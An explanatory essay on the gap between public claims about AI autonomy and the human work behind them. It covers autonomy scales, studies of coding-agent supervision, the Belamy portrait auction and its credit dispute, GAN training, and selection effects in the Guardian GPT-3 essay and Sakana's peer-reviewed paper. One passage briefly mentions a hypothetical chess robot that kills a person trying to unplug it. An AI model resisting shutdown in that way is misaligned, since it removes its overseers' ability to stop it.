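# How Public Stories About AI Autonomy Differ From What the Engineers Did

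## What "autonomous" means and where people do the work

Autonomy, in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), is the extent to which a system carries out a task without a person choosing, correcting or operating it. A system can be highly autonomous at one step of a job and not at all at the next, but public accounts rarely describe the steps. An autonomy claim is a public statement that an AI system did something by itself. Companies, auctioneers and news media have made many such claims since 2018, when the auction house Christie's sold a portrait that a group of artists had produced with AI software. Some overstate the machine's part, because people chose the data, picked the result or operated the equipment, while others credit people with work that software did.

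"Artificial intelligence" is a loose term. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists protein-shape prediction, chess programs, machine translation, recommendation systems and text generators as things called AI, and argues that the single label makes separate, purpose-built systems look like one flexible learner. That description doesn't fit the newest language models well, since a single model can translate, write code and prove theorems. Her warning about the label still holds, and it is a reason to ask what kind of program "AI" refers to in a news story.

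In recent cases the AI is usually a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Engineers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, using a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions are good. They then train it further, using ratings of its answers, to follow instructions. The text a user types in is called the prompt. Nobody writes the model's sentences in advance or sets a rule for each answer, which is one reason people find it natural to say that the machine "decided" something.

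An AI agent is a language model with tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model writes a request, for instance to open a web page or run a piece of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. They note that OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes of models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Neither description covers what users still have to do. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over.

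### The steps of the work

A pipeline is the series of steps from an idea to a published result, and the human share is the part that people do.

The work starts when somebody decides that there should be a portrait, a delivery robot or a safety test. With a language model, somebody usually sets a new goal in every request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

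Next, people choose which pictures, texts or recordings to collect, throw some out and often label the rest by hand. Other people made most of those pictures and texts. Someone then has to write the code that trains and runs the system, and the machine's share of that work has grown quickly. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae based its October 2026 headline, "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September", on the company's securities filing. These percentages don't show who decided what the code should do.

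Training runs for days or months with little human intervention, but people decide beforehand how large the model is, which data it trains on and which behaviour is rewarded. People can also contribute a great deal through the prompt, which may be one line or pages of instructions that set the topic, structure, tone and argument of the answer. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which kind of prompt was used.

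Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. For the longest one in a thousand runs, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These times are easy to confuse with figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR grades tasks by how long they would take a human, so a "five-hour" result does not mean that a model ran for five hours. Anthropic explained this distinction in the February study. Yet in *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that METR had found a newer model could work for at least 16 hours, which most readers will take to mean 16 hours of unattended work.

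After the run, people choose which outputs the public sees. Suppose a program writes a decent poem one time in fifty. An editor who asks for 200 poems can expect about four decent ones, and if she prints only the best, her readers can't tell what the other 199 were like. The program did write the poem, but the editor's selection makes it seem consistently talented.

People also step in while a system works to approve an action, correct a mistake or take the controls. Some do this from far away, like the remote operators of delivery robots. Anthropic found that this supervision changes with practice. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving every step to watching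 and intervening. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Finally, a person or another program checks the result, and somebody publishes it. Whoever writes the caption, headline or press release decides how much of the earlier work the public learns about. Researchers have tested in experiments how that wording shifts readers' sense of risk and blame.

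### Autonomy by degrees

Scales of autonomy are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) briefly traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlling undersea machines to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use today. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine four different levels, which a single number for the whole system would hide.

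An invented example shows the effect. A town council buys an AI agent that watches a river and drafts flood warnings.

| Step | Who does the work | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Council staff decide to warn residents about one river | None |
| Data | Staff choose three water gauges and a contractor connects them | None |
| Prompt | Staff write two pages on tone, street names and danger levels | None |
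| Running | The agent reads the gauges every ten minutes, day and night, and drafts a warning when the water passes a danger level | High |
| Selection | The agent offers three drafts and the duty officer picks one | Low |
| Publishing | The officer sends the message to residents | None |

A local newspaper headline such as "AI saves town from flood" would overstate the agent's part in five of the six rows. If the council replied that the software is only a tool, it would be wrong about the sixth row, because no employee was watching the river at three in the morning.

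Suppose the council lets the agent pick a draft and send it. The last two rows change, although the model is no more capable than before. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can set an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separately from its capability. They grade agents by the user's role, which ranges from operator, who directs everything, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can only monitor. The duty officer in the example is an approver, and becomes an observer if the sign-off is removed. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on an agent's tools. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

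Anthropic estimated that a human was in the loop in some way for 73% of the actions that agents took through its public API, and concluded that users give models less autonomy than they can handle. The 73% is a rough figure because Claude classified each action separately and could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

### The machine's autonomy and the designer's

So far, "autonomy" has had its engineering meaning, but in everyday speech it means a person's capacity to choose freely and be responsible for the choice. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argued in *Reframing AI Discourse* that talk about AI confuses the two meanings.

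They explain the engineering sense with small examples. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no human help while it runs, but nobody would call it autonomous, because the programmer fixed every step in advance. But a share-trading program that buys from whichever company scores best depends on data that arrive while it runs. If two companies tie, one version of the program prompts its owner to choose, and another breaks the tie alphabetically or with a random number. The second version is more autonomous, though it has no wishes about shares and its designers chose the tie-break. Similarly, a sprinkler with a moisture sensor is more autonomous than one on a timer. In this sense, a machine is more autonomous when humans intervene less and it has a wider range of actions. This also makes it harder to predict, mainly because nobody is watching what it responds to.

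Johnson and Verdicchio argue that people who do not know how the software works hear "autonomous" and imagine free will and private interests. They say "sociotechnical blindness", the habit of leaving out all the people whose decisions made a system what it is, contributes to this mistake. They propose distinguishing the computational artefact (the program or robot) from the AI system, which also includes the people who launch, feed, monitor and use the artefact and the institutions they work in. A military drone may select its own targets, but officers decide when to launch it and when to call it back. On this view, the people who release a harmful machine are responsible for the harm.

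Johnson and Verdicchio wanted partly to calm fears that they thought might hold back AI research, and this part of their argument is now dated. They disputed AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of a chess robot that kills a person trying to unplug it, replying that the robot could not do this unless somebody had given it the sensors, limbs and instructions. They treated software, even software that learns, as staying within limits set by programmers, and gave the example of a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs on Twitter but never learned to use internet banking. An agent with a web browser can now operate a banking site without anyone having programmed that action. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) drew on 57 interviews with AI professionals and millions of news articles and social media posts. One of the main disputes they identified is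 whether designers specify what AI does or its abilities emerge from sheer scale. Johnson and Verdicchio's point about responsibility still holds, since somebody gave the agent its browser, but their reassurance about predictability no longer does.

### From the Mechanical Turk to "fauxtomation"

People hid inside supposedly automatic machines long before computers existed. In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Austrian court the Mechanical Turk, a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes that sat behind a cabinet and appeared to play chess. Before each game Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors to display the clockwork, while a chess master inside slid out of view on a moving seat. The player followed the game by candlelight, with the help of magnets in the pieces, and moved the figure's arm with levers. The Turk toured Europe and America for decades and beat Napoleon. Many spectators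 suspected a trick. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person controlled it, but he relied on the bad argument that a real machine would never lose. The first full explanation was published in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the machine. By 1878 a London inventor had a chess figure, Mephisto, that a person controlled from another room.

Amazon later named a website after the Turk, where companies pay people to do small tasks such as labelling training data. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea "artificial artificial intelligence". Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* also covers x.ai, a company with an "automated" assistant for scheduling meetings, where human trainers were reviewing almost all the incoming e-mail in 2016. In *The Automation Charade* (2018), the writer and film-maker Astra Taylor proposed the word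 "fauxtomation". Her example was the ordering kiosk at McDonald's, which a former chief executive had presented as a machine that replaces workers. Customers now typed in the orders themselves, unpaid, and employees still carried out the food. Unlike the Turk, the kiosk has nobody hidden inside, but the story leaves out that the customer's typing is work. Taylor worried that employers exaggerate what machines can do to frighten workers, a different concern from Johnson and Verdicchio's worry about needless fear of machines. *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges* (2024), a study of self-service checkouts and content moderation, extends her idea by treating human repair work as a permanent part of automated systems, though companies tend to present it as a stopgap.

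### Questions for each case

"Fauxtomation" refers only to overstating how much a machine did. A public story can also understate it, by crediting a person with the machine's work or playing down what an agent did while nobody was watching. The same six questions apply to both kinds of error.

- Who set the goal, and how narrowly?
- Who supplied the material? This covers the training data, the prompt and the tools, and in a test also the invented situation in which the researchers placed the model.
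- How many attempts were there, and how many of them did the public see?
- Who chose among the results? If another program did the choosing, the choice belongs to the machine's share.
- Who stepped in while the system ran, and how often? If nobody did, how long did it run, and what did it do in that time?
- What did the company, the auction house or the newspaper tell the public, and which of the other five answers did it leave out?

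## The Belamy portrait and how it was sold

Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy, from La Famille de Belamy* in New York on 25 October 2018. It is a blurred portrait of an invented gentleman in a dark coat, printed on canvas and set in a gilded frame. Christie's had expected it to fetch $7,000 to $10,000. Bidding lasted more than six minutes, and an anonymous telephone bidder won at $350,000. The auction house's fee, called the buyer's premium, brought the price to $432,500. According to Artnet News' *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations, Fetching $432,500*, this was the second-highest price in a sale of prints that also included works by Jeff Koons and Banksy. It was also the only lot with no artist's name, and has a line of algebra in the corner where a painter would sign.

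### How the network makes a picture

The algebra describes a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a method that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A GAN consists of two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The generator takes a short list of random numbers and turns it into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training collection and not from the generator. Training goes round a loop:

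1. The program picks a batch of pictures at random from the training collection. It also draws a batch of random number lists, and the generator turns each list into an image.
2. The discriminator scores both batches. The program adjusts the discriminator slightly, so that it would give the collection's pictures higher scores and the generated images lower ones.
3. The generator makes fresh images from new random lists, and the discriminator scores them. The program works out which changes to the generator's numbers would have raised those scores, and makes a small change in that direction.
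4. The program goes back to step 1 and continues until somebody stops it.

The generator's images start as noise. They come to resemble the collection, although the generator never receives the paintings, only corrections passed back through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve in response to the other.

The signature on the canvas is the formula for this contest:

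$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log(D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

- *x* is a picture from the training collection, and *z* is a list of random numbers.
- *G*(*z*) is the image that the generator makes from that list.
- *D*(*x*) is the discriminator's score for a real picture, and *D*(*G*(*z*)) its score for a generated one.
- log is the logarithm. It is 0 when the number inside is 1 and falls steeply as that number nears 0, so a confident wrong score costs a great deal.
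- 𝔼 is an average, taken over many pictures where the small letter is *x* and over many random lists where it is *z*.
- max *D* means that training adjusts the discriminator to make the whole sum as large as possible, and min *G* means that it adjusts the generator to make the sum as small as possible.

If the discriminator gives a real portrait 0.9 and a generated one 0.1, the sum is about −0.21, close to the maximum of 0. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.8, the sum falls to about −1.71. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the contest has one ideal end point, where the generated images are distributed exactly like the collection, the discriminator gives every picture 0.5 and the sum is −log 4, about −1.39. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, which real networks don't have. They also found that the generator learns too slowly from the original formula when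 its images are still poor, and suggested that it maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead. The signature shows the original formula, but most working programs use this variant.

The gentleman and the frock coat come from *x*, the pictures that somebody collected. The formula has no term for either, and it doesn't determine when to stop training or which *z* to print.

In 2014, GAN images were small and noisy, and training often failed. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, found design rules that made training stable on most image collections. They built both networks mainly from layers that pass small filters across an image, and rescaled the numbers between most layers. Their deep convolutional GAN, or DCGAN, turned 100 random numbers into an image 64 pixels wide.

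### Who did what

Robbie Barrat, a teenage artist and programmer, adapted Chintala's DCGAN code for paintings and put it online. He doubled the image width to 128 pixels and added a scraper, a program that downloads every picture in a chosen category from the website WikiArt. He also posted networks he had already trained, so that anyone could generate pictures without training a network themselves.

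Obvious, the group that sold the portrait, was made up of three 25-year-old friends in Paris, Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier. Caselles-Dupré, who was starting a doctorate in machine learning, described their work in two interviews with Jason Bailey, who writes about digital art on the website Artnome. In the first, *Collective Behind Christie's AI Art Tells All* (Bailey, 2018), he said that the three went through the training pictures by hand, adjusted the settings and looked for the best moment to stop training. They started with 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century and threw out paintings with two faces in them. In the second, *The Truth Behind Christie's $432K AI Art Sale* (Bailey, 2018), he said that they then tried several programs for enlarging the result. An image 64 pixels wide, printed at 60 centimetres, would have pixels nearly a centimetre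 across.

The three members of Obvious printed the picture, signed it with the formula and framed it in gilded wood. They also invented the sitter, one of eleven members of a fictional family whose surname is a pun on Goodfellow's (*bel ami* is roughly "good friend" in French). Christie's lot entry for *Edmond de Belamy, from La Famille de Belamy* lists Obvious as the "publisher" and names no artist.

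| Step | Who did it | In Christie's lot entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the method | Goodfellow and colleagues | The method's name, without theirs |
| Making it work on images | Radford, Metz and Chintala | Absent |
| Writing the code | Chintala, with Barrat's version for paintings | Absent |
| Painting the training pictures | Portrait painters over six centuries | Absent |
| Collecting and sorting the pictures | Obvious, using Barrat's scraper | Absent |
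| Training the network | Obvious, by its own account | Absent |
| Computing the image | The generator | "Generative Adversarial Network print" |
| Choosing, enlarging, printing, signing and framing | Obvious | "Publisher" |

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which also reports experiments on credit and blame, gives a similar list of contributors. It adds that Obvious received all of the $432,500, and that neither Barrat nor the researchers received any. But $82,500 of that was the buyer's premium, which goes to the auction house.

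### What Obvious, Christie's and the press said

Obvious sent journalists a press release in early 2018. Its motto was "creativity isn't only for humans", and it announced that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". A Paris collector, Nicolas Laugero-Lasserre, then bought one of the portraits for around €10,000. Richard Lloyd, who ran the prints department at Christie's, learned of Obvious from an Artnet article about that purchase. He admitted that he was no expert on AI (Carrigan, 2018, *Will the market for artificial intelligence art take off?*).

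Christie's announced the sale in August, in a release that Art & Object's *Christie's to Auction Artwork Created by an Algorithm* (2018) reprinted. In it, Lloyd said the house was offering a work that "has entirely been realized by an algorithm", but the release also called the portrait "conceived by" Obvious, which is hard to reconcile with "entirely". The release described the discriminator as reviewing all the outputs until it could no longer tell the result from a human's work, which makes it sound as though the network, rather than a person, picked the finished picture. But a discriminator that can no longer tell the difference gives every image about the same score, so its scores can't be used to choose which one to frame. By Caselles-Dupré's account, he and his friends decided when to stop.

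Christie's used its best-known line about the portrait, that it "is not the product of a human mind", in the release and again in a longer feature, *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*. The feature later gives a more careful account of authorship. Caselles-Dupré said that if the artist is whoever makes the image, the artist was the machine, but if it is whoever has the vision and wants to share a message, "then that would be us". Ahmed Elgammal, who runs an art and AI laboratory at Rutgers University, said of his own similar experiments that a human in the loop asks the questions and the machine gives answers.

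Reporters mostly repeated the claim that a machine had made the portrait. Antiques Trade Gazette described it as "created solely by artificial intelligence". AFP's *Algorithm art fetches $432,500 at NY auction* (2018) opened by calling it "made by algorithm", and a few sentences later named Fautrel as the artist who had run the portraits through the algorithm. A Reuters headline called the picture a "robot-made Rembrandt", though the work involved neither a robot nor Rembrandt. Even *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's Sold for $432,500* (Dobush, 2018), an article about whose code it was, said in its first paragraph that an algorithm and not a human had created the portrait.

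Caselles-Dupré took some of this back before the auction. In *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think* (Bailey, 2018), he called the early slogans "clumsy communication" from a time when nobody was paying attention, and said that with hindsight they were "a big mistake". He also complained that Obvious had "totally lost control of how the press talks about us". He said that when he objected to the Rembrandt headline, the journalist apologised and told him that was how it worked, but by then the agency's clients had republished the story under the same title. He denied ever saying that the group might patent "its" algorithm, which he found ridiculous because Goodfellow had invented the method and anybody could use it.

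Both halves of his account are partly true. The words "robot" and "Rembrandt" did not come from Obvious. But the story that the portrait was "created by artificial intelligence" did, and he was still telling a version of it after Christie's had announced the sale, when many people were paying attention. He told Artnet News that if an algorithm can be creative, this one "is the closest to the human mind's creativity".

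### The dispute over credit

Barrat objected to the idea that the machine worked alone. He told Bailey that with GAN art, people pick the training pictures, design the network, train it and sort through what it produces. Obvious's own description of its work confirms the picking, training and sorting, and the research papers account for the network's design. Barrat did not say that the same people did all four, and the quarrel that followed was about whether they had.

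Barrat said that Obvious had "almost immediately started producing work identical to the outputs" of the networks he had posted. On that account, the three friends had downloaded a finished network, fed it random numbers and picked a result, without training anything themselves. In his instructions for the code, Barrat asks users to credit him and forbids them to sell what the pre-trained networks produce.

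Tom White, an artist and academic in New Zealand, tested the suspicion by running Barrat's model himself, and got portraits that look almost exactly like Edmond de Belamy. He called the resemblance "suspiciously close", as Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie's Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence* reported, and regarded the work as appropriation. But the resemblance doesn't show whether Obvious used Barrat's trained model or trained its own. Obvious admitted that it had collected its portraits with Barrat's scraper from the same website, and a network of the same design trained on much the same pictures would also produce blurred portraits of men in dark coats.

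Caselles-Dupré maintained that Obvious had trained its own network with Chintala's public code, had taken mostly the scraper from Barrat, and had asked Barrat's permission. He gave Bailey a video as partial proof. Elsewhere he was less firm, conceding that not much of the code had changed but insisting on the effort of "working on the computer, making it work". He also asked for a higher-resolution version and about the pre-trained networks on the public discussion pages of Barrat's project, according to Hyperallergic's *Christie's Sells "AI-Generated" Art for $432,500 As Controversy Swirls*. Those requests don't show which network made the portrait. A saved copy of the network, with a log of its training, could have come much closer to settling that question.

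Mario Klingemann, a German artist who works with GANs, told Bailey that Barrat did "two thirds of the work", and said elsewhere that he did "probably 90%". Both are rough estimates that depend on Obvious having used the pre-trained network, which is disputed. Klingemann thought Obvious did not need to credit Goodfellow, because he regarded Goodfellow's method as a production tool, like a brush or Photoshop.

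Before the sale, Barrat told Bailey that the missing credit did not bother him too much. He minded that "this uninspired low-res GAN generation and the marketers behind it" got the publicity when other artists were doing far more with the same technique. He named Helena Sarin, who draws by hand and trains networks to extend her drawings. By the day of the auction he was angrier, and asked on Twitter whether he was crazy to think that Obvious had just used his network and was selling the results. Obvious replied with a screenshot of its request to use the code. Barrat answered that he had not known what the request was for, and that he had asked for credit a few weeks later, when he saw the images on sale. Dobush thought Barrat was unlikely to have a legal claim to the money because he had released the code under an open licence.

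Whoever was right, the machine's share stays the same. Either Barrat or Obvious trained the network, and in both versions a person did it.

### The case for the machine's part

Barrat's four points leave out the step between training and choosing, in which the model generated the image. Nobody drew the face, and nobody at Obvious decided that its features should be smeared or that the sitter should be too far towards the upper left of the canvas. Caselles-Dupré attributed the distortion to the discriminator, which looks for features such as a face and shoulders and is easier to fool than a human eye. In interviews, he told Bailey that the algorithm was a small but significant part of the process and that the artists' part was the most important.

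Experiments on DCGANs support the claim that the generator learns more than its users put in. Radford and colleagues trained one on about three million photographs of bedrooms, without labels marking any bed or window. When they moved gradually from one random list to another, a room with no window turned into a room with a giant one. They then marked the windows by hand in a small set of images, used those images to find the internal features that responded to windows, and switched those features off. The network mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. So the generator had learned something like a separate component for windows, which nobody had programmed.

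Caselles-Dupré saw "some kind of creativity" in a program that makes images outside its training set. When Bailey raised the sceptics' view that a GAN only approximates the distribution of its training pictures, he replied that the answer depends on how one defines creativity and is a matter of point of view. The network does make new images, and it does so by approximating that distribution. In the engineering sense, the image-making step was highly autonomous, because the generator computed every pixel without human intervention. But that step was short, and people did all the preparation and judged the results. Christie's used the word "entirely" as if the whole job had been as autonomous as that one step.

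Another defence comes from art history. Artists have argued about who makes a work since 1917, when Marcel Duchamp submitted a factory-made urinal, signed "R. Mutt", to an exhibition in New York. Klingemann wondered why Obvious had "missed the opportunity to declare their work as an AI-readymade", and held that an artist, unlike a scientist, has no obligation to cite earlier work. On this view, Obvious was making a reasonable joke about authorship when it signed the canvas with a formula.

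Shaw, in *Fool the Discriminator*, a London Review of Books blog post, doubted that the comparison with Duchamp flatters the sale. Duchamp was testing a society's rule that anybody who paid the fee could exhibit, and the society quietly removed his urinal. Obvious intended no such provocation, and Christie's, instead of resisting, proclaimed a historic first and a new market. Luke (2018), in *We must not let the art market hoodwink us*, was harsher, calling the portrait a digital print made with code that other artists had pioneered. The art-historical defence works for the signature but much less well for a sale announcement, which buyers read as a statement of how the object was made.

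The story may have raised the price. Smithsonian Magazine called the formula "the entire draw of the otherwise mundane portrait", which is plausible given that the portrait sold for 43 times its high estimate. Bailey had a different reason to want it. He preferred the work of at least twenty other AI artists, but said he would have bid aggressively if he could afford to, because this would always be the first AI work at a major auction house. One sale isn't enough to tell how much of the price came from the appeal of a machine author and how much from the appeal of owning a first.

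### How auction houses described later works

In 2019 Sotheby's named Obvious as the artist when it offered another Belamy family portrait, *La Baronne de Belamy*, at $20,000 to $30,000. Christie's also named Obvious as the artist in a later listing for another of its works, *Grande Ammiraglio Navas*. There Christie's wrote that the members of Obvious "amalgamated 15,000 portraits" to create *Edmond de Belamy*, which its release had credited entirely to an algorithm.

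Obvious has also changed its wording. Its *About Us* page describes building algorithms and "producing artworks using those tools". A 2021 interview with Caselles-Dupré was headlined *Creativity remains human* (Caune, 2021), reversing the old motto. In Sorbonne University's *When art meets artificial intelligence*, he said that art is defined by a person's desire to express a message, not by technique.

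In November 2024, though, Sotheby's again sold a work credited to a machine, a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that the British gallerist Aidan Meller conceived in 2019. *How AI is shaking up the art scene* (Dege, 2024) gives the estimate for the portrait, titled *A.I. God*, as about $150,000. It sold for $1,084,800. Sotheby's presented it as the first artwork by a humanoid robot to come to auction. Fortune's *Robot artist Ai-Da's portrait of Alan Turing shatters auction records* (2024) even included a quotation from the robot about the value of "my work".

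People did more of the work than "by a humanoid robot" suggests. Meller worked with a team of nearly 30 people. *Robot artist's Turing portrait fetches surprising sum at auction* explains that the system interpreted photographs of Turing and produced several paintings, which then became one final portrait. Unlike the Belamy print, the picture did involve a robot making marks on a surface. The project's own page, Ai-Da Robot's *A.I. God. Portrait of Alan Turing*, lists algorithms, a computer vision system and a robotic arm. It calls all three Ai-Da's, which leaves out the people who built them.

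Christie's took the opposite line in its first sale devoted to AI art, which ran online from 20 February to 5 March 2025. In its overview, *Augmented Intelligence* (2025), it named the artists, from the computer-art pioneer Harold Cohen to Refik Anadol, and promised to explore "human agency in the age of AI". It also said the artists "incorporate and collaborate with" AI, which still casts the software as something of a partner.

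Christie's had a practical reason to emphasise people. Brady (2025) reported that almost 6,500 people had signed an open letter asking it to cancel the sale, because many of the works came from AI models trained on copyrighted pictures without a licence. The missing credit in 2018 had mainly been a programmer's, but this time it belonged to the people who had made the training pictures. Christie's answered, in a statement printed by Resident (2025), that the artists were using AI to enhance their bodies of work and not to replace human creativity. That statement addresses who made the works on sale, but not the letter's complaint about where the training pictures came from.

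The auction raised $728,784, with Anadol's top lot at $277,200. Artdaily's *Augmented Intelligence totals $728,784 at Christie's* (2025) reported that the sale beat its initial estimate, but HENI's *Refik Anadol Leads Christie's Online $728,800 'Augmented Intelligence' Auction* (2025) added up the lots' low estimates, got $806,100, and concluded that the sale had fallen short. The 28 lots sold, out of an original 34, together brought in less than Ai-Da's portrait of Turing. The difference may reflect what buyers will pay for a machine author, but the Turing portrait, like Edmond de Belamy, was also sold as a first.

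## People who choose, edit and check: from a newspaper essay to mathematical proofs

The art collective Obvious could generate as many portraits as it liked, and it chose the few it printed. Newspapers, companies and researchers choose from the output of language models in the same way. How much their choosing contributes depends mainly on how many outputs they had to choose from, and basic probability is enough to calculate it.

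### How selection changes the odds

Suppose that each time somebody runs a program, it has a probability *p* of producing something good enough to publish. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of getting at least one good output is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance that one output is good enough | 1 try | 8 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
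|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 57% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 8% | 39% | 99.3% |

The second program succeeds a tenth as often as the first. But somebody who runs it 500 times and publishes only the best result will look as successful as somebody who does the same with 50 runs of the first. A reader can therefore learn little about a program from one published success without knowing *n*.

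The formula assumes that each run is independent of the others. But a model that lacks the necessary knowledge may fail on every run, so fifty tries can help less than the table suggests. Someone also has to recognise the good output, which takes seconds for a limerick and can take weeks for a proof.

The number of tries matters for a claim about the program, such as "this model writes good essays", but not for a claim about one output. A good essay is just as good, and a correct proof just as correct, if the program made forty-nine failed attempts first.

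### An essay from eight drafts

In September 2020 The Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The "robot" was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year. A note at the end, quoted in Bernoff's *Will GPT-3's AI make writers obsolete?*, explained what people had contributed. The newspaper wrote the instructions, which were to write about 500 words in simple language on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. It also wrote the opening lines, in which the narrator says it is not human, mentions Stephen Hawking's warning about AI and promises not to destroy anybody. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, gave the instructions and opening to GPT-3, which produced eight essays. The editors then took what they thought were the best parts of each, cut some lines and moved others.

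An editor is much more likely to get a good essay by combining parts of several essays than by picking a whole one. In an invented example where an essay has five paragraphs, each with an even chance of being good, all five are good in about 3% of essays. An editor who picks from eight whole essays finds one with five good paragraphs 22% of the time. If she can choose each paragraph from any of the eight, she can assemble five good ones 98% of the time, though she then has to make them fit together. Real essays don't divide so neatly, but the Guardian's method was closest to combining paragraphs.

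GPT-3 wrote the sentences, and no earlier program could have written them so fluently. But people chose the subject, thesis, tone and narrator beforehand and the structure afterward, so the word "entire" in the headline was wrong. The Guardian had given GPT-3 the part of an AI addressing humans. The narrator's line "I taught myself everything I know just by reading the internet" was also wrong, because engineers at OpenAI had trained GPT-3. RMIT, an Australian university, quoted that line when it asked whether software had really written the whole article.

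The Guardian published its prompt and the number of drafts, which is more than Christie's had disclosed about the Belamy portrait. Press Gazette quoted a critic who thought the result was reasonable journalism but found it odd that the newspaper mentioned the human prompts and editing only at the end. Other readers complained that the editing made it hard to judge how much of the writing came from GPT-3. Brent Bailey, in *A Robot Didn't Write This Article*, placed the piece among other viral articles supposedly written by robots.

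### A paper that passed peer review

The Japanese company Sakana AI tried a stricter test, in which the judges did not know where the output came from. In *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), it announced what it believed to be the first "fully AI-generated" paper to pass the peer review that human scientists face. The system came up with a hypothesis, wrote and ran the experiments, analysed the results and wrote the manuscript. It also did some selecting, trying several versions of an experiment and developing the more promising ones.

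Sakana gave the system a broad topic. Its staff then read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the three they thought best to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia had approved it. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as it had arranged.

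Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* reports that the successful paper, on a method for helping neural networks generalise, got reviewers' scores of 6, 7 and 6. A paper on detecting crop pests got 3, 7 and 4, and one on mislabelled training data got 3 from all three reviewers. Reviewers' judgements depend partly on luck, as the spread in the pest paper's scores illustrates, so submitting several papers improves the odds that one is accepted. If each paper had a one-in-three chance, at least one of the three would get in about 70% of the time.

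Sakana's staff had already discarded the manuscripts they thought weaker, so one success in three is also not the system's success rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many papers the system wrote and how the discarded ones would have scored. TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review* concluded that the claim was not necessarily untrue but had caveats, including that workshops accept papers more readily than main conferences do.

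"AI-generated" fairly describes the text and experiments in the accepted paper, but "passed peer review" refers to one paper that people had picked. Sakana's researchers were more cautious in their technical paper, *The AI Scientist-v2*, where they wrote that checking the system's output takes a lot of time and that the system struggles to produce really novel hypotheses.

### Work the machine had not done

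In January 2024 the comedy podcast Dudesy released *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour-long YouTube special that imitated the voice of Carlin, who died in 2008. The podcast's hosts, the writer Chad Kultgen and the actor Will Sasso, presented Dudesy as a "comedy AI" that directed their show. Fortune (2024) quoted Kultgen calling the show the first podcast "created by, controlled by and written by, to some degree," an artificial intelligence. In the special, the Dudesy character claimed that it had listened to all of Carlin's material and imitated him as a human impressionist would.

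Carlin's daughter called the special a "poorly executed facsimile", and a lawsuit followed. A spokesperson for the show, Danielle Del, then told The New York Times that Kultgen had written it. Smithsonian magazine reported that the case ended in a settlement. The evidence for human authorship is therefore a statement the show made while it was being sued. The statement fits what some observers already suspected, that the hosts were continuing a joke they had begun in 2022.

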